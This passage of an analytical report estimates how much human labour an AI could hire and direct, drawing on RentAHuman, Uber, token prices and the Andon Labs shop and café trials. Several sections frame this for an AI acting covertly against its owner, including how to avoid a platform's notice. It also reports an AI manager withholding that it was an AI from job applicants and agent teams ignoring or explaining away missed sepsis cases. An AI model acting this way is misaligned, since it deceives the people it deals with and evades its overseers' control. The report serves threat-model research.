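Each of the four terms after "registered" is a share of the people left after the previous step. Active people still look for work on the site. Nearby people can get to the job at a reasonable cost. Qualified people have the skill, the tools and any license the job requires. Willing people would accept the job at the price offered.

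*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides some evidence about the share of registered workers who are active. It covers the 303 listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20, 2026, when the site reported 539,000 registered workers. The text reports 50,953 applications, but the table adds up to 29,953. Even if every application came from a different worker, only 5.6% to 9.5% of registered workers had applied for any of these jobs. The active share is probably lower because keen workers tend to apply for several jobs, although the count also misses applications to listings that had already disappeared.

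The site's early revenue suggests that even fewer workers were committed. In *RentAHuman*, a company profile by the startup investor Y Combinator, founder Alexander Liteplo claims that the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 a month in recurring revenue within two weeks of its launch. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that workers could pay $9.99 a month for a verified account. If all the recurring revenue came from these subscriptions, about 2,000 people were paying, or 0.4% of users.

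The table assumes that 5% of the profiles are active. The other shares are guesses for a simple job in one large city.

| Step | Share kept | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | | 787,000 |
| Active | 5% | 39,350 |
| Nearby | 1% | 394 |
| Qualified | 50% | 197 |
| Willing | 50% | 98 |

If these 98 people each worked ten hours a week for 50 weeks, they would supply 49,000 hours a year, or about 25 worker-years. For a job that needs an electrician, the qualified share might be 1% instead of 50%, which would leave two people. An AI with simple jobs all over the world could drop the "nearby" step and get about 2,500 worker-years, but few projects are spread so evenly.

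If each of the four shares is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of nine. The true number could easily be three or 200 worker-years instead of 25.

### What people and agents post on RentAHuman

The listings on RentAHuman are better evidence of the demand for workers than of the supply. The 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected offered 12,049 places, because a single listing can be for hundreds of people. Some of the largest offered 500 people about $1 each to follow a social media account. The median price was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of the listings offered less than $10.

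Customers filled only 295 of these 12,049 places, or 2.4%, though one table in Mehta and Deshkumar's paper gives an even lower rate of 0.8%. The paper also states that 97.4% of the listings were full or partly full, which can't be right, since 168 of the 303 listings were still open and 50 had been cancelled. Mehta and Deshkumar seem to have divided the 295 filled places by the 303 listings.

There were between 2.5 and 4.2 applications for every place, but most customers didn't follow through. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings that customers had marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places.

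The market had grown by the end of May, when *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 981 listings, 980 on RentAHuman and one on its rival Human Pages. Customers had already cancelled 531 of them. Removing advertisements, offers of services and listings that contained no task left 779 real tasks. Only 404 of these showed any applications, despite the hundreds of thousands of profiles on the market.

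RentAHuman's rivals had almost no listings. Human Pages had one in May and no open ones in August, while GoHireHumans went from none to four.

Physical work made up 48.5% of YeckehZaare's tasks, or 378 listings. Mehta and Deshkumar found much less in February. They counted 14 listings that required the worker to be at a particular place, although they also reported that 91.7% of jobs were open to remote workers, which would imply about 25. Part of the difference comes from how the work was defined. YeckehZaare's coders read each listing and marked any that required action in the physical world, while a customer may tick "remote" for an outdoor job that a worker in any city could do.

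It is hard to tell how many of the customers are AI agents. In February, 99 of the 303 listings (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post a job without using the website. People can use these channels too, and an agent that operates a web browser looks like a person, so the true share of listings posted by agents could be higher or lower. The site's labels don't help, because they described the customer as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the programmatic channels.

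In May, 72 of the 779 tasks were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, under only 20 display names. Of those 72 tasks, 54 (75%) involved physical action, compared with 44.7% of the tasks from customers labeled human. A few busy customers could have produced the whole difference, and 30 of the 72 tasks were field research, so it may not mean that agents mainly hire people for what they can't do themselves.

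Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. One such customer, the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler, paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." Another customer paid someone €9 to walk in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it.

### Willingness, proof and completed jobs

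Customers on RentAHuman often demand proof, which can make a job less attractive. Of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks, 37.1% required photos, 30.9% required proof of the worker's identity, 26.6% required video and 10.7% required proof of where the worker had been. In addition, 19.4% required work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. An AI has reason to ask for proof because it can't inspect the result in person.

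There is no good evidence that these demands drive workers away. Listings with heavier demands had slightly fewer applications per place, but YeckehZaare found that this difference disappeared after accounting for how long each listing had been up. Workers were not very selective about the purpose of the job either. Two of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar classed as abusive drew 72 and 79 applications, compared with a median of 29 for all listings. Applying takes little effort, though, and some of these applicants might have backed out once they learned more.

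Completed jobs are better evidence of supply than applications. In March 2026, when RentAHuman had more than 590,000 workers, co-founder Patricia Tani told Becher that workers had completed over 5,500 jobs. The site had opened on February 1, so this is a yearly rate of roughly 51,000 jobs. If an average job took an hour, the site was delivering about 26 worker-years of labor a year to all its customers, including work done at a keyboard.

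That figure is a minimum estimate of supply, because many workers wanted jobs and didn't get them. Becher describes a Wired journalist who offered to work for $5 an hour and heard nothing from any agent. But nobody has tested whether the site could deliver much more. At the median price of $25, the smallest reference budget, $100,000, would pay for 4,000 jobs, nearly three-quarters of the total completed by March. The middle budget would pay for about 11,000 jobs a day, almost as many as all the places on offer in February.

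### Ride and delivery platforms

Uber is a much better guide to how many people will take short jobs from strangers through an app. In the last quarter of 2025, 9.7 million people a month drove or delivered for the company, according to Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026). They earned a total of more than $24 billion that quarter, or about $825 each per month. Nearly all of this was human work, since self-driving cars provided 0.1% of ride-hailing trips worldwide.

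Uber trips have since risen to 4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including deliveries, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. That was 16% more than a year earlier and is equivalent to an annual rate of 16.4 billion.

If an average trip takes half an hour of a worker's time, including the drive to the pickup and some waiting, the trips add up to 8.2 billion hours a year. As a check, drivers and couriers earn $24 billion a quarter, or $96 billion a year, which is 4.8 billion hours at $20 an hour or 9.6 billion at $10. A round figure of 8 billion hours, or 4 million worker-years, is therefore probably right to within a factor of two.

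Dividing 8 billion hours among 9.7 million people gives each about 16 hours a week, or about 0.4 of a worker-year. Even a count of people who actually work through an app in a given month therefore overstates the available labor by a factor of more than two.

Uber is only part of the market, since DoorDash, Meituan, Didi and others also have large workforces. But Uber's customers can only order a driver to carry a person or a package, not to repair a boiler or spend a week assembling machines. The 8 billion hours show that millions of people accept directions from an app. Many of them would presumably consider other simple jobs, but an AI would have to recruit them outside Uber.

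S should exclude online gig work. People who label data or design logos at home may be numerous, but they add no physical labor unless they agree to do physical work and live near the job. Online platforms can also close, and an AI that relied on a single platform for its workers could lose all of them. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) announces that this marketplace for small online tasks closed permanently on September 30, 2026.

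### Customers and employers

Most physical labor comes through building firms, staffing agencies and ordinary employment, which require more of the buyer than an app does.

| Route | What the buyer usually needs | Who employs the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Ride, delivery or odd-job platform | An account and a means of payment | Usually nobody, since the worker is self-employed |
| Building, moving or repair firm | A contract, often a deposit, and access to the site | The firm |
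| Staffing agency | A registered business with good credit and a safe workplace | The agency |
| Direct hiring | A registered business with a payroll, tax accounts and insurance | The buyer's business |

Some courts and governments treat drivers as employees of the platform, and others don't. The customer has no duties as an employer in either case.

An AI could use the first two routes as an ordinary customer, as long as a person or company holds the account or signs the contract. Uber already lets people look for rides and restaurants inside ChatGPT, but they have to complete the order in Uber's own apps. Uber also sells courier deliveries to other businesses through Uber Direct, which online stores can build into their checkout. An AI running such a store would be buying physical labor with every sale, and the couriers would have no reason to care who managed the store.

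A single order to a building or repair firm can bring a whole crew with its own foreman and tools, which makes firms the easiest source of skilled labor for an AI that has money but no company. Their capacity is limited in the short run, though. A good firm may be booked for months, and a new customer then has to wait or pay enough for the firm to postpone another job.

Staffing agencies can provide many people quickly because they have already recruited them. The agency pays the workers and handles their taxes, but the client supervises them, so the client needs premises and somebody responsible for safety. Direct hiring reaches the most workers, including those who would never take a job by the hour, but it is the slowest route. Both routes require a legally registered business, which an AI working against its owner would need other people to set up and run.

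### What one buyer could take

No single buyer could hire everyone on a platform, so S must be a fraction of the total. A buyer taking 0.1% of Uber's volume would get 8 million hours a year, or 4,000 worker-years. A buyer taking 1% would get 80 million hours, or 40,000 worker-years.

These fractions are small compared with Uber's normal growth. At the current rate of 16% a year, its volume grows by 0.1% about every two and a half days and by 1% about every three and a half weeks. If a buyer built up to 1% over a year and spread its orders in proportion to existing trips, Uber's growth that year would rise from 16% to about 17%, and other customers would hardly notice the effect on prices.

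But a project usually concentrates its demand in a few places. If the buyer placed all its orders in a city with 1% of Uber's trips, orders equal to 0.1% of Uber's worldwide volume would raise demand there by 10%, and orders equal to 1% would double it.

The effect on pay then depends on how readily people work more hours when they can earn more. If hours rise in proportion to pay, a 10% increase in hours requires 10% higher pay, and doubling the hours requires doubling the pay. If workers respond more strongly, so that hours rise with the square of pay, a 10% increase in hours requires about 5% higher pay, and doubling the hours requires about 41% higher pay. Both responses are assumptions. In either case, the buyer and its competitors pay the higher rate for all their hours, including those they were already getting at the old rate.

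A buyer that can choose when to hire would have less effect on prices. Uber reports that demand in Austin on a typical Monday is about 45% of Saturday's. Moving orders from Saturday to Monday would therefore reduce the effect on prices, although many Saturday drivers have other jobs on Monday and wouldn't be available. Deliveries and inspections can often wait a few days, but a job that keeps a whole crew together can't be scheduled around each worker's slack hours.

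A buyer of this size would attract attention well before it moved prices. Uber had 215 million monthly customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer, so a buyer of 0.1% of its trips would order as many as 215,000 average customers do, or about 45,000 trips a day. Uber's staff would know about such a customer, as they would about a large retailer that used its couriers. This is a reason to use a much lower S for a covert effort.

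### How fast an employer could grow

Direct hiring depends on how many people are changing jobs. Suppose that 3% of Mexico's 1.55 million construction helpers change employers each month, and that one new employer pays enough to attract a tenth of them. It would hire 4,650 people a month at first. It would also lose 3% of its own workers each month, so its growth would slow as it got larger.

On these assumptions the employer would have 1,000 workers after about a week, 10,000 after a little over two months and 100,000 after nearly three years. It could never have more than 155,000, a tenth of the occupation, because at that size it would lose as many workers each month as it hired. Higher pay would raise the limit, and hiring in several countries or occupations at once would shorten the wait. But attracting a tenth of everyone who changes jobs in a national occupation is ambitious for a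 new company, and the model leaves out the time it takes to open offices and find supervisors.

Skilled workers are scarcer. If a region has 500 suitable technicians and 3% change jobs each month, only 15 become available. A new employer that attracted a tenth of those would hire one or two a month. It could hire faster by outbidding other employers, bringing in technicians from elsewhere or training beginners, but each would raise costs or delay the project.

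### Supply ceilings for the three budgets

| Source of workers | Hours a year | Worker-years |
|---|---|---|
| RentAHuman, simple jobs in one large city | 50,000 | 25 |
| 0.1% of Uber's volume | 8 million | 4,000 |
| 1% of Uber's volume | 80 million | 40,000 |
| Direct hiring of construction helpers in Mexico, after three years | 200 million | 100,000 |

A low estimate for S is 50,000 hours a year, for an AI that depends on a small marketplace in one city. The middle estimate is 8 million. This assumes the AI can buy simple work in many places as an ordinary customer, and that odd-job platforms and local firms can together supply about a thousandth as many hours as Uber. The high estimate is 200 million, which requires a large legal employer and several years of hiring.

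The smallest reference budget buys 2,000 hours at $50 an hour, which is 4% of the low estimate. The money would therefore run out long before the workers did, unless only a few people nearby could do the job.

A budget of $100 million a year buys 2 million hours of work, which is 40 times the low estimate of supply and a quarter of the middle one. Whether the market could supply that much depends on the kind of work. An AI that wanted deliveries, inspections and small repairs across a whole country could find enough people. If it needed all 1,000 workers in the same town, local supply would limit how many it could hire unless it paid workers to move there.

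At $50 an hour, the largest budget, $10 billion a year, would buy 200 million hours of labor. That is 25 times the middle estimate of supply and equal to the high one, so an AI could spend the whole budget on labor only by becoming a major employer or the customer of many large firms. At $5 an hour, it would buy 2 billion hours, ten times the high estimate, so the supply of workers would limit how much labor the AI could buy.

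## How many workers an AI could direct at once

The last of the three ceilings in the formula is D, the AI's capacity to direct workers. A human manager can keep track of only a few dozen people, but an AI can run many copies of itself, so its capacity depends on how much computing it takes to direct each worker, what that computing costs, and how well the copies work together.

### Three levels of supervision

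Closer supervision takes more computing. At the lightest level, the AI sends a written task and checks the result. With closer supervision, it exchanges messages and photographs with the worker during the job. At the closest level, it guides the worker continuously through a camera and an earpiece, much like the arrangements imagined by Cotra and by Davidson and Hadshar.

AI companies charge by the token, the unit of text, image or sound that a model processes. Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the company's most expensive models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, including reasoning, starting on December 1, 2026.

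To direct a four-hour job such as assembling shelves, the AI writes the instructions, chooses a worker, answers a few questions and checks five photographs of the finished shelves. According to Google's *Media resolution*, a Gemini 4 model turns a photograph into 1,120 tokens by default, so the photographs add only 5,600. If the model reads 40,000 tokens and writes 8,000 over the whole job, it reads 10,000 and writes 2,000 per hour of labor, which costs about 8 cents an hour.

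The AI could check more thoroughly if the worker filmed the job. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash answers questions about hour-long videos with roughly 90% accuracy for about 10 cents each. At that price, the AI could check every job, but if it were wrong one time in ten, it would pass some bad work and reject some good work.

Now suppose the worker sends a photograph and a short message every five minutes. Each of the 12 exchanges in an hour adds about 1,600 new tokens, but the model also has to reread the plan and the earlier messages. If these average 15,000 tokens, the model reads about 200,000 tokens an hour, nine-tenths of them repeats. Google charges only $0.20 per million for repeats that it has kept in temporary storage, which cuts the cost of reading from 80 cents to about 12. The model's replies and reasoning take another 12,000 tokens and cost 24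 cents, so the total is 36 cents an hour.

The choice of model affects the cost more than these assumptions do. With the same token counts and OpenAI's September 2026 prices, an hour of messages and photographs would cost about 1 cent with GPT-6 Luna and about $1 with GPT-6 Astra.

Continuous guidance takes far more tokens. Google's live models process 258 tokens of video (one frame) and 25 tokens of sound a second, or about 1.02 million tokens an hour. Gemini 3.8 Live costs $1 per million tokens of video and $3 per million tokens of sound, so processing an hour of input once costs $1.20. Ten minutes of speech from the model adds 18 cents.

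The actual bill would be higher, because Google charges for everything in the session's memory each time the worker and the model exchange words. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* gives this memory's limit as 128,000 tokens. In long sessions, developers can have the system discard or summarize the oldest material. By default, the system does this when the memory is 80% full and cuts the contents by half, so the memory holds about 77,000 tokens on average. With one exchange a minute, Google would charge for 4.6 million tokens an hour, and the total hourly cost would be about $5.60. With an exchange every ten seconds, it would be about $33.

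The memory limit also means that, at these rates, the model keeps only the last three to six minutes of video. If the worker put a part in a drawer an hour ago, the AI can say where it is only if it recorded the location somewhere else. One frame a second is also too slow for some work. Google warns against using its live models for fast-changing video, such as high-speed sports, and the same problem would arise with a saw or a moving crane.

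### Workers per copy

A copy here means one running instance of a model, handling one request at a time. If a copy writes 50 tokens a second and stays idle half the time so that workers seldom have to wait, it can write for 30 minutes of each hour. An hour of work with a final check takes 2,000 tokens, or 40 seconds of writing, so one copy can serve 45 workers. An hour of work with messages and photographs takes 12,000 tokens, or four minutes of writing, so one copy can serve seven or eight. Continuous guidance needs one copy per worker.

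| Supervision | Tokens per worker-hour | Cost per worker-hour | Workers per copy | Copies for 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written task, check at the end | 12,000 | $0.08 | 45 | 22 |
| Messages and photographs | 212,000 | $0.36 | 7.5 | 133 |
| Camera and earpiece | 4.6 million | $5.60 | 1 | 1,000 |

The number of copies depends mostly on money, since an AI can rent them by the token, but providers also set limits. Google allows each project on its business platform 1,000 live sessions at once and 4 million tokens a minute. One worker's video and sound come to about 17,000 new tokens a minute, so the token limit would restrict the AI to about 235 workers, or about 50 if repeated tokens also count. A large company could negotiate a higher limit, but an AI working against its owner would find that harder.

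The cost of supervision belongs in c, the all-in cost of an hour of labor. At $50 an hour, a final check adds less than 0.2%, messages and photographs add 0.7%, and continuous guidance adds 11%. A budget of $100 million a year would buy 1.8 million hours with continuous guidance, instead of 2 million with no supervision.

Guidance adds a larger share to the cost of work where labor is cheap. If an hour of work costs $5, continuous guidance more than doubles the price, while messages and photographs add only 7%. An AI hiring in a poor country would probably use messages for most of the work and turn on the camera for difficult steps.

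### How many people a human can supervise

The number of people who report to one manager, called the span of control, varies a lot with the work. In the 1950s the sociologist Joan Woodward surveyed about 100 manufacturing firms in South Essex, England. First-line supervisors in mass production typically had 40 to 50 people under them, while those in continuous-process plants, such as chemical works, had 10 to 20.

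In 1933, the management consultant V. A. Graicunas proposed that spans are small because a manager has to deal with the relationships among subordinates as well as with each subordinate. The number of relationships grows much faster than the number of subordinates, and his formula gives 100 relationships for five subordinates and 222 for six. Woodward's larger spans suggest that many of these relationships need little attention when the work is routine.

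Suppose a human foreman costs $75 an hour and supervises 15 people. This adds $5 to each worker-hour, nearly the same as continuous guidance from an AI. The foreman can also walk around the site, pick up a tool and stop somebody from lifting a beam badly. The AI can watch every worker all the time, which no foreman can do. But for lighter forms of supervision, the AI costs a small fraction of what a foreman does.

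### What gig platforms already do

Ride and delivery platforms direct far more workers than a human manager could. Uber's software assigns work to millions of people who have no foreman. It matches each request with someone nearby, offers a price, supplies the address and a route, tracks their phone and collects a rating afterwards.

The software leaves nearly everything physical to the worker. Drivers decide when to work, maintain the car, handle traffic, find the right entrance and calm angry passengers. The platform doesn't need to explain any of this, because it recruits people who can already drive.

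This works because the trips are separate and all consist of the same few steps. The phone's position is good evidence that the driver completed them. If a driver gets lost, one passenger arrives late and the other trips go on as before.

Rewiring a building differs in each of these respects. The right instruction depends on what the electrician finds behind the wall, and a photograph of the finished wall may not show a bad connection. If the electrician is late, the plasterers have to wait. A model that can interpret photographs and answer questions could direct more varied jobs than Uber's software does, but it would still have to manage how one person's work affects another's. Although the platforms are strong evidence that software can direct millions of errands, they are therefore weak evidence that it can run a building site.

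### Joint projects and the cost of coordination

When errands are independent, twice as many copies of the AI can direct twice as many couriers, and the copies hardly need to communicate. A joint project also needs a common plan, handovers from one worker to the next, and a shared record of what people have done and found.

The number of pairs of workers who might need to coordinate grows much faster than the number of workers. Among n workers there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 workers make 45 pairs, 1,000 make 499,500, and 100,000 make about 5 billion. Most pairs never need to talk, but somebody has to work out which ones do.

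A hierarchy reduces the number of connections. Suppose 1,000 workers are in crews of ten, with one AI coordinator for each crew, one for every ten crews and one at the top. This takes 111 coordinators. Each worker and each coordinator below the top reports to one coordinator, so there are 1,110 connections, compared with 499,500 if every worker were connected to every other worker.

The coordinators would cost very little. One that reads a 50,000-token plan and ten short reports every hour, then writes a page or two, would cost about 24 cents an hour at Gemini 4 Carbon's prices. All 111 would cost about $27 an hour, or less than 3 cents per worker.

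The larger problem is lost information. A message between workers in distant crews may have to pass through five coordinators: two on the way up, the one at the top, and two on the way down. If each coordinator passes on an important detail correctly 95% of the time, it gets through all five only 77% of the time. Each step also takes time, so a crew may pour the concrete before a warning arrives. Direct contact between neighboring crews would avoid some of these losses but would require more connections.

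Two copies of the same model start a project with the same information, but after a morning with different crews, each has information the other lacks. Shared records help only if the copies keep them up to date and read them.

### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Teams of AI agents can also fail because no agent takes charge of the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, in which every agent used the same model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each programmer, and the programmers had no direct contact with each other. The researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

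In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The researchers chose these numbers so that no program could meet both, and the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A program that treats fewer patients also costs less, so the teams had given up much more safety for savings rather than simply doing worse work.

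To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. On average, an agent noticed the harm in 27% of the teams' runs. Team agents that noticed were more likely than single agents to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in a crowd may fail to help in an emergency.

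Across the five models, the teams caught 24 points less than the single agents. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them.

The evidence from a second task, building a program that recommends news articles, was weaker. Programs built by teams recommended more misinformation than those built by single agents, but the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. The same three behaviors explained 16% of the gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the first task and the smallest on this one, so a better model doesn't reliably make a better team.

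Group chats and having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for ensuring that the system met them, with permission to change anybody's work. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' score by 32 points, enough to overtake the single agents. On the news task, it closed about two-thirds of the gap.

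These agents wrote software, and no human workers took part. But an AI running a building site would divide the work in a similar way, and each copy might check that its own crew's wall was straight while none checked that the roof would fit. Putting one copy in charge of the whole result would cost almost nothing, though the news task suggests that this might not fully solve the problem.

### When direction is the binding limit

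Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, on engineering work lasting days. This is the best evidence on how many copies can work together. Subagents are copies or other models that each handle part of a job. If each subagent directed one worker, the AI could run a joint project with about 1,000 people. This estimate is generous, because a model can inspect software files and undo mistakes in them, while a physical mistake such as a badly drilled hole can be permanent. But a subagent that used messages and photographs could direct seven people instead of one.

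| Kind of work | Hours a year | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project, continuous guidance, one ordinary account | 100,000 | 50 |
| Joint project with 1,000 subagents | 2 million | 1,000 |
| Separate, standard tasks with a check at the end | at least 200 million | at least 100,000 |

The figure for separate tasks is a minimum. At 8 cents per hour of work checked, checking 200 million hours would cost $16 million and take about 2,200 copies of the AI, so computing would not be an obstacle for anyone who could afford the labor.

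With the smallest reference budget, a one-time $100,000, direction is almost never the binding limit. That budget buys 2,000 hours of labor at $50 an hour. Directing those hours would cost $160 with a final check, $720 with messages and photographs, and $11,200 with continuous guidance.

With $100 million a year, whether money or the ability to direct workers limits the AI depends on the work. If the AI is paying for deliveries and inspections across a country, it will run out of money long before it has more workers than it can direct. If it is running one joint project, the budget buys 2 million hours of labor at $50 an hour, which is also the middle estimate of what the AI could direct. If its copies coordinated any worse than Anthropic's description suggests, it could afford more labor for that project than it could direct.

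An AI spending $10 billion a year on a single joint project would clearly be limited by how much labor it could direct. The money would buy 200 million hours, a hundred times the middle estimate of what it could direct. If the goal allows, the AI could get around this limit by dividing the work into a hundred largely unrelated projects. For separate tasks bought through apps and local firms, the supply of workers would run out first, since the middle estimate of supply is only 8 million hours.

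An AI can also leave most of the directing to people. If it hires building firms whose site managers each look after 50 workers, it deals with 2,000 managers instead of 100,000 workers. Directing those managers by messages and photographs would take about 270 copies. As with any hired foreman, c goes up, and the AI has less control over how the work gets done. This arrangement also helps when the AI doesn't know enough to direct the work itself, as in Lee's example of the semiconductor plant. More copies would not help there, because they would all lack the same knowledge.

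## How much useful work comes out of a paid hour

Money, supply and direction determine how many hours of work an AI gets. The yield, y, is how much useful work each of those hours produces, where 1 is the amount produced in an hour of ordinary well-managed work. That ordinary hour includes some mistakes and wasted time, so an AI that managed people better than most bosses do could get a yield above 1.

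The yield is easier to estimate as the product of three ratios:

y = time on task × work that stands × speed

Time on task is the share of paid hours that workers spend on something the project needs. Work that stands is the share of that work nobody has to redo or throw away. Each ratio compares the AI's workers with well-managed ones, who would score 1 on all three. The all-in cost, c, already includes travel and normal waiting, so time on task should subtract only the extra idle hours the AI's management causes.

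### Andon Market

The longest public trials of an AI managing employees come from Andon Labs, the startup that partnered with Anthropic on the shop run by Claudius. Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see how they fail. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in company offices, each managed by AI agents that could pay Andon's staff to restock the shelves.

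In a larger trial in 2026, the company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Gig workers built the interior, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*, and the shop opened in April, selling books, candles, prints and games.

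Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that some got an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna sometimes said it was an AI only when an applicant asked, because it expected the news to deter good candidates. It hired two full-time workers and managed them by email and phone, watching the shop through security cameras.

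Andon Labs kept several jobs for itself. It was the workers' legal employer and guaranteed their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depended on the AI's judgment alone (Fortune, 2026). It also said that it would overrule illegal or unethical decisions. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under the agent's name, Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed employees' schedules without asking anyone, but had to refer a broken checkout tool to the humans it called the Board.

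Some of Luna's mistakes happened before anybody did any work. It tried to hire a painter for the storefront and picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because of Yelp's location menu. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Moneywise describes this as a failure to schedule anyone that day. It also reports that Luna once arranged for a technician to meet an Andon employee at the shop early on a Sunday, when the employee wasn't working.

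The shop also depended on Luna being available. Customers paid by picking up a telephone and telling Luna what they wanted to buy. When two members of a psychiatry department in Boston visited in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to take any payment. The visitors spent about two weeks ordering two mugs by email, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

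### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

Six days before hiring anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook that set a formal written warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for continued lateness. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder, Luna recorded only six of these late arrivals. On one shift when the worker was alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

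When Luna noticed lateness, it responded with reminders and extra training, but it took no formal step for months. The handbook had dropped out of its working memory. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems with the same worker. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then changed its mind, but the worker went anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" to keep the worker from leaving the shop unattended.

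Eventually the people at Andon Labs stepped in and asked Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the worker was the right fit, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal. The humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out in August. To fill the vacancy quickly, Luna proposed a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

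Andon Labs says this is probably the first time an AI boss has fired a person, but admits it had to remind Luna to act. The months before the dismissal are more useful for estimating the yield. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, said a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier. Luna could apply the policy once somebody pointed to it, but did not check it again unprompted. An AI working without its owner's knowledge would have nobody to remind it.

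The direct loss of labor was smaller than it may seem. If each shift lasted eight hours, the 23 shifts came to 184 hours. Even if the worker had been 68 minutes late all 17 times, with full pay, the missing time would be about 19 hours, or 10% of the total. The damage to the business was probably greater, since a shop that opens late also loses customers.

Better models would probably have handled the case sooner. The Star reports that Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web reports Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both are older than Fable 5.2. When Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones also chose dismissal, while weaker ones hesitated more. However, the replay started after someone had already raised the problem, so it provides little evidence that newer models would remember their own rules for four months.

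### The shop's finances

Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 during the experiment. Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and its lack of business sense. Andon Labs had never expected a profit.

This loss is hard to judge because Ynet doesn't specify whether the workers' wages came out of the balance. Two people working full-time for four months put in about 1,330 hours. At $29 an hour, the earlier estimate for steady American work, they would cost about $38,700, almost exactly the amount lost. If their wages came out of Luna's budget, the shop's sales covered nearly all its other costs, but if Andon Labs paid them separately, the shop lost almost $39,000 before wages.

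Neither reading gives the yield directly. A shop with excellent workers can lose money if nobody wants its candles, and much of a shop's spending in its first months goes on stock and furniture that it still owns.

### The café in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona, which used Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a strong start. After Andon Labs sent it the lease, Mona drew up a prioritized list of tasks, including the food registration, the landlord's approvals and a $13,000 deposit. Within days it had advertised for baristas, rejected applicants without enough specialty coffee experience and scheduled interviews. It hired two people and managed them through Slack.

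Mona also found ways to bring in money. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that people could exchange for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days.

Day-to-day operations went worse. Mona had contracts with bakeries but sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes none, which left the café without sandwiches, according to PC Gamer. It often messaged the baristas when they were off duty. Willison (2026) quotes Andon's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall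 of Shame.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports sales of more than $5,700 since the opening, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. If the two baristas each worked 40 hours a week, they worked 160 hours in the first 14 days, and the café's $4,000 in sales over that period came to about $25 per paid hour. If the $4,000 includes the two special deals, ordinary sales were about $17 an hour, which had to cover coffee, bread and rent as well as wages. Few cafés make a profit in their first two weeks, so these figures reflect the difficulty of the business more than Mona's management.

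### What the shop and the café imply for the yield

Most of the famous mistakes wasted goods rather than labor. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them up for sale. Like the eggs and the tomatoes, the seat covers came out of the materials budget, and workers lost only the time spent unpacking them. Lowering the yield to account for them would count the same waste twice.

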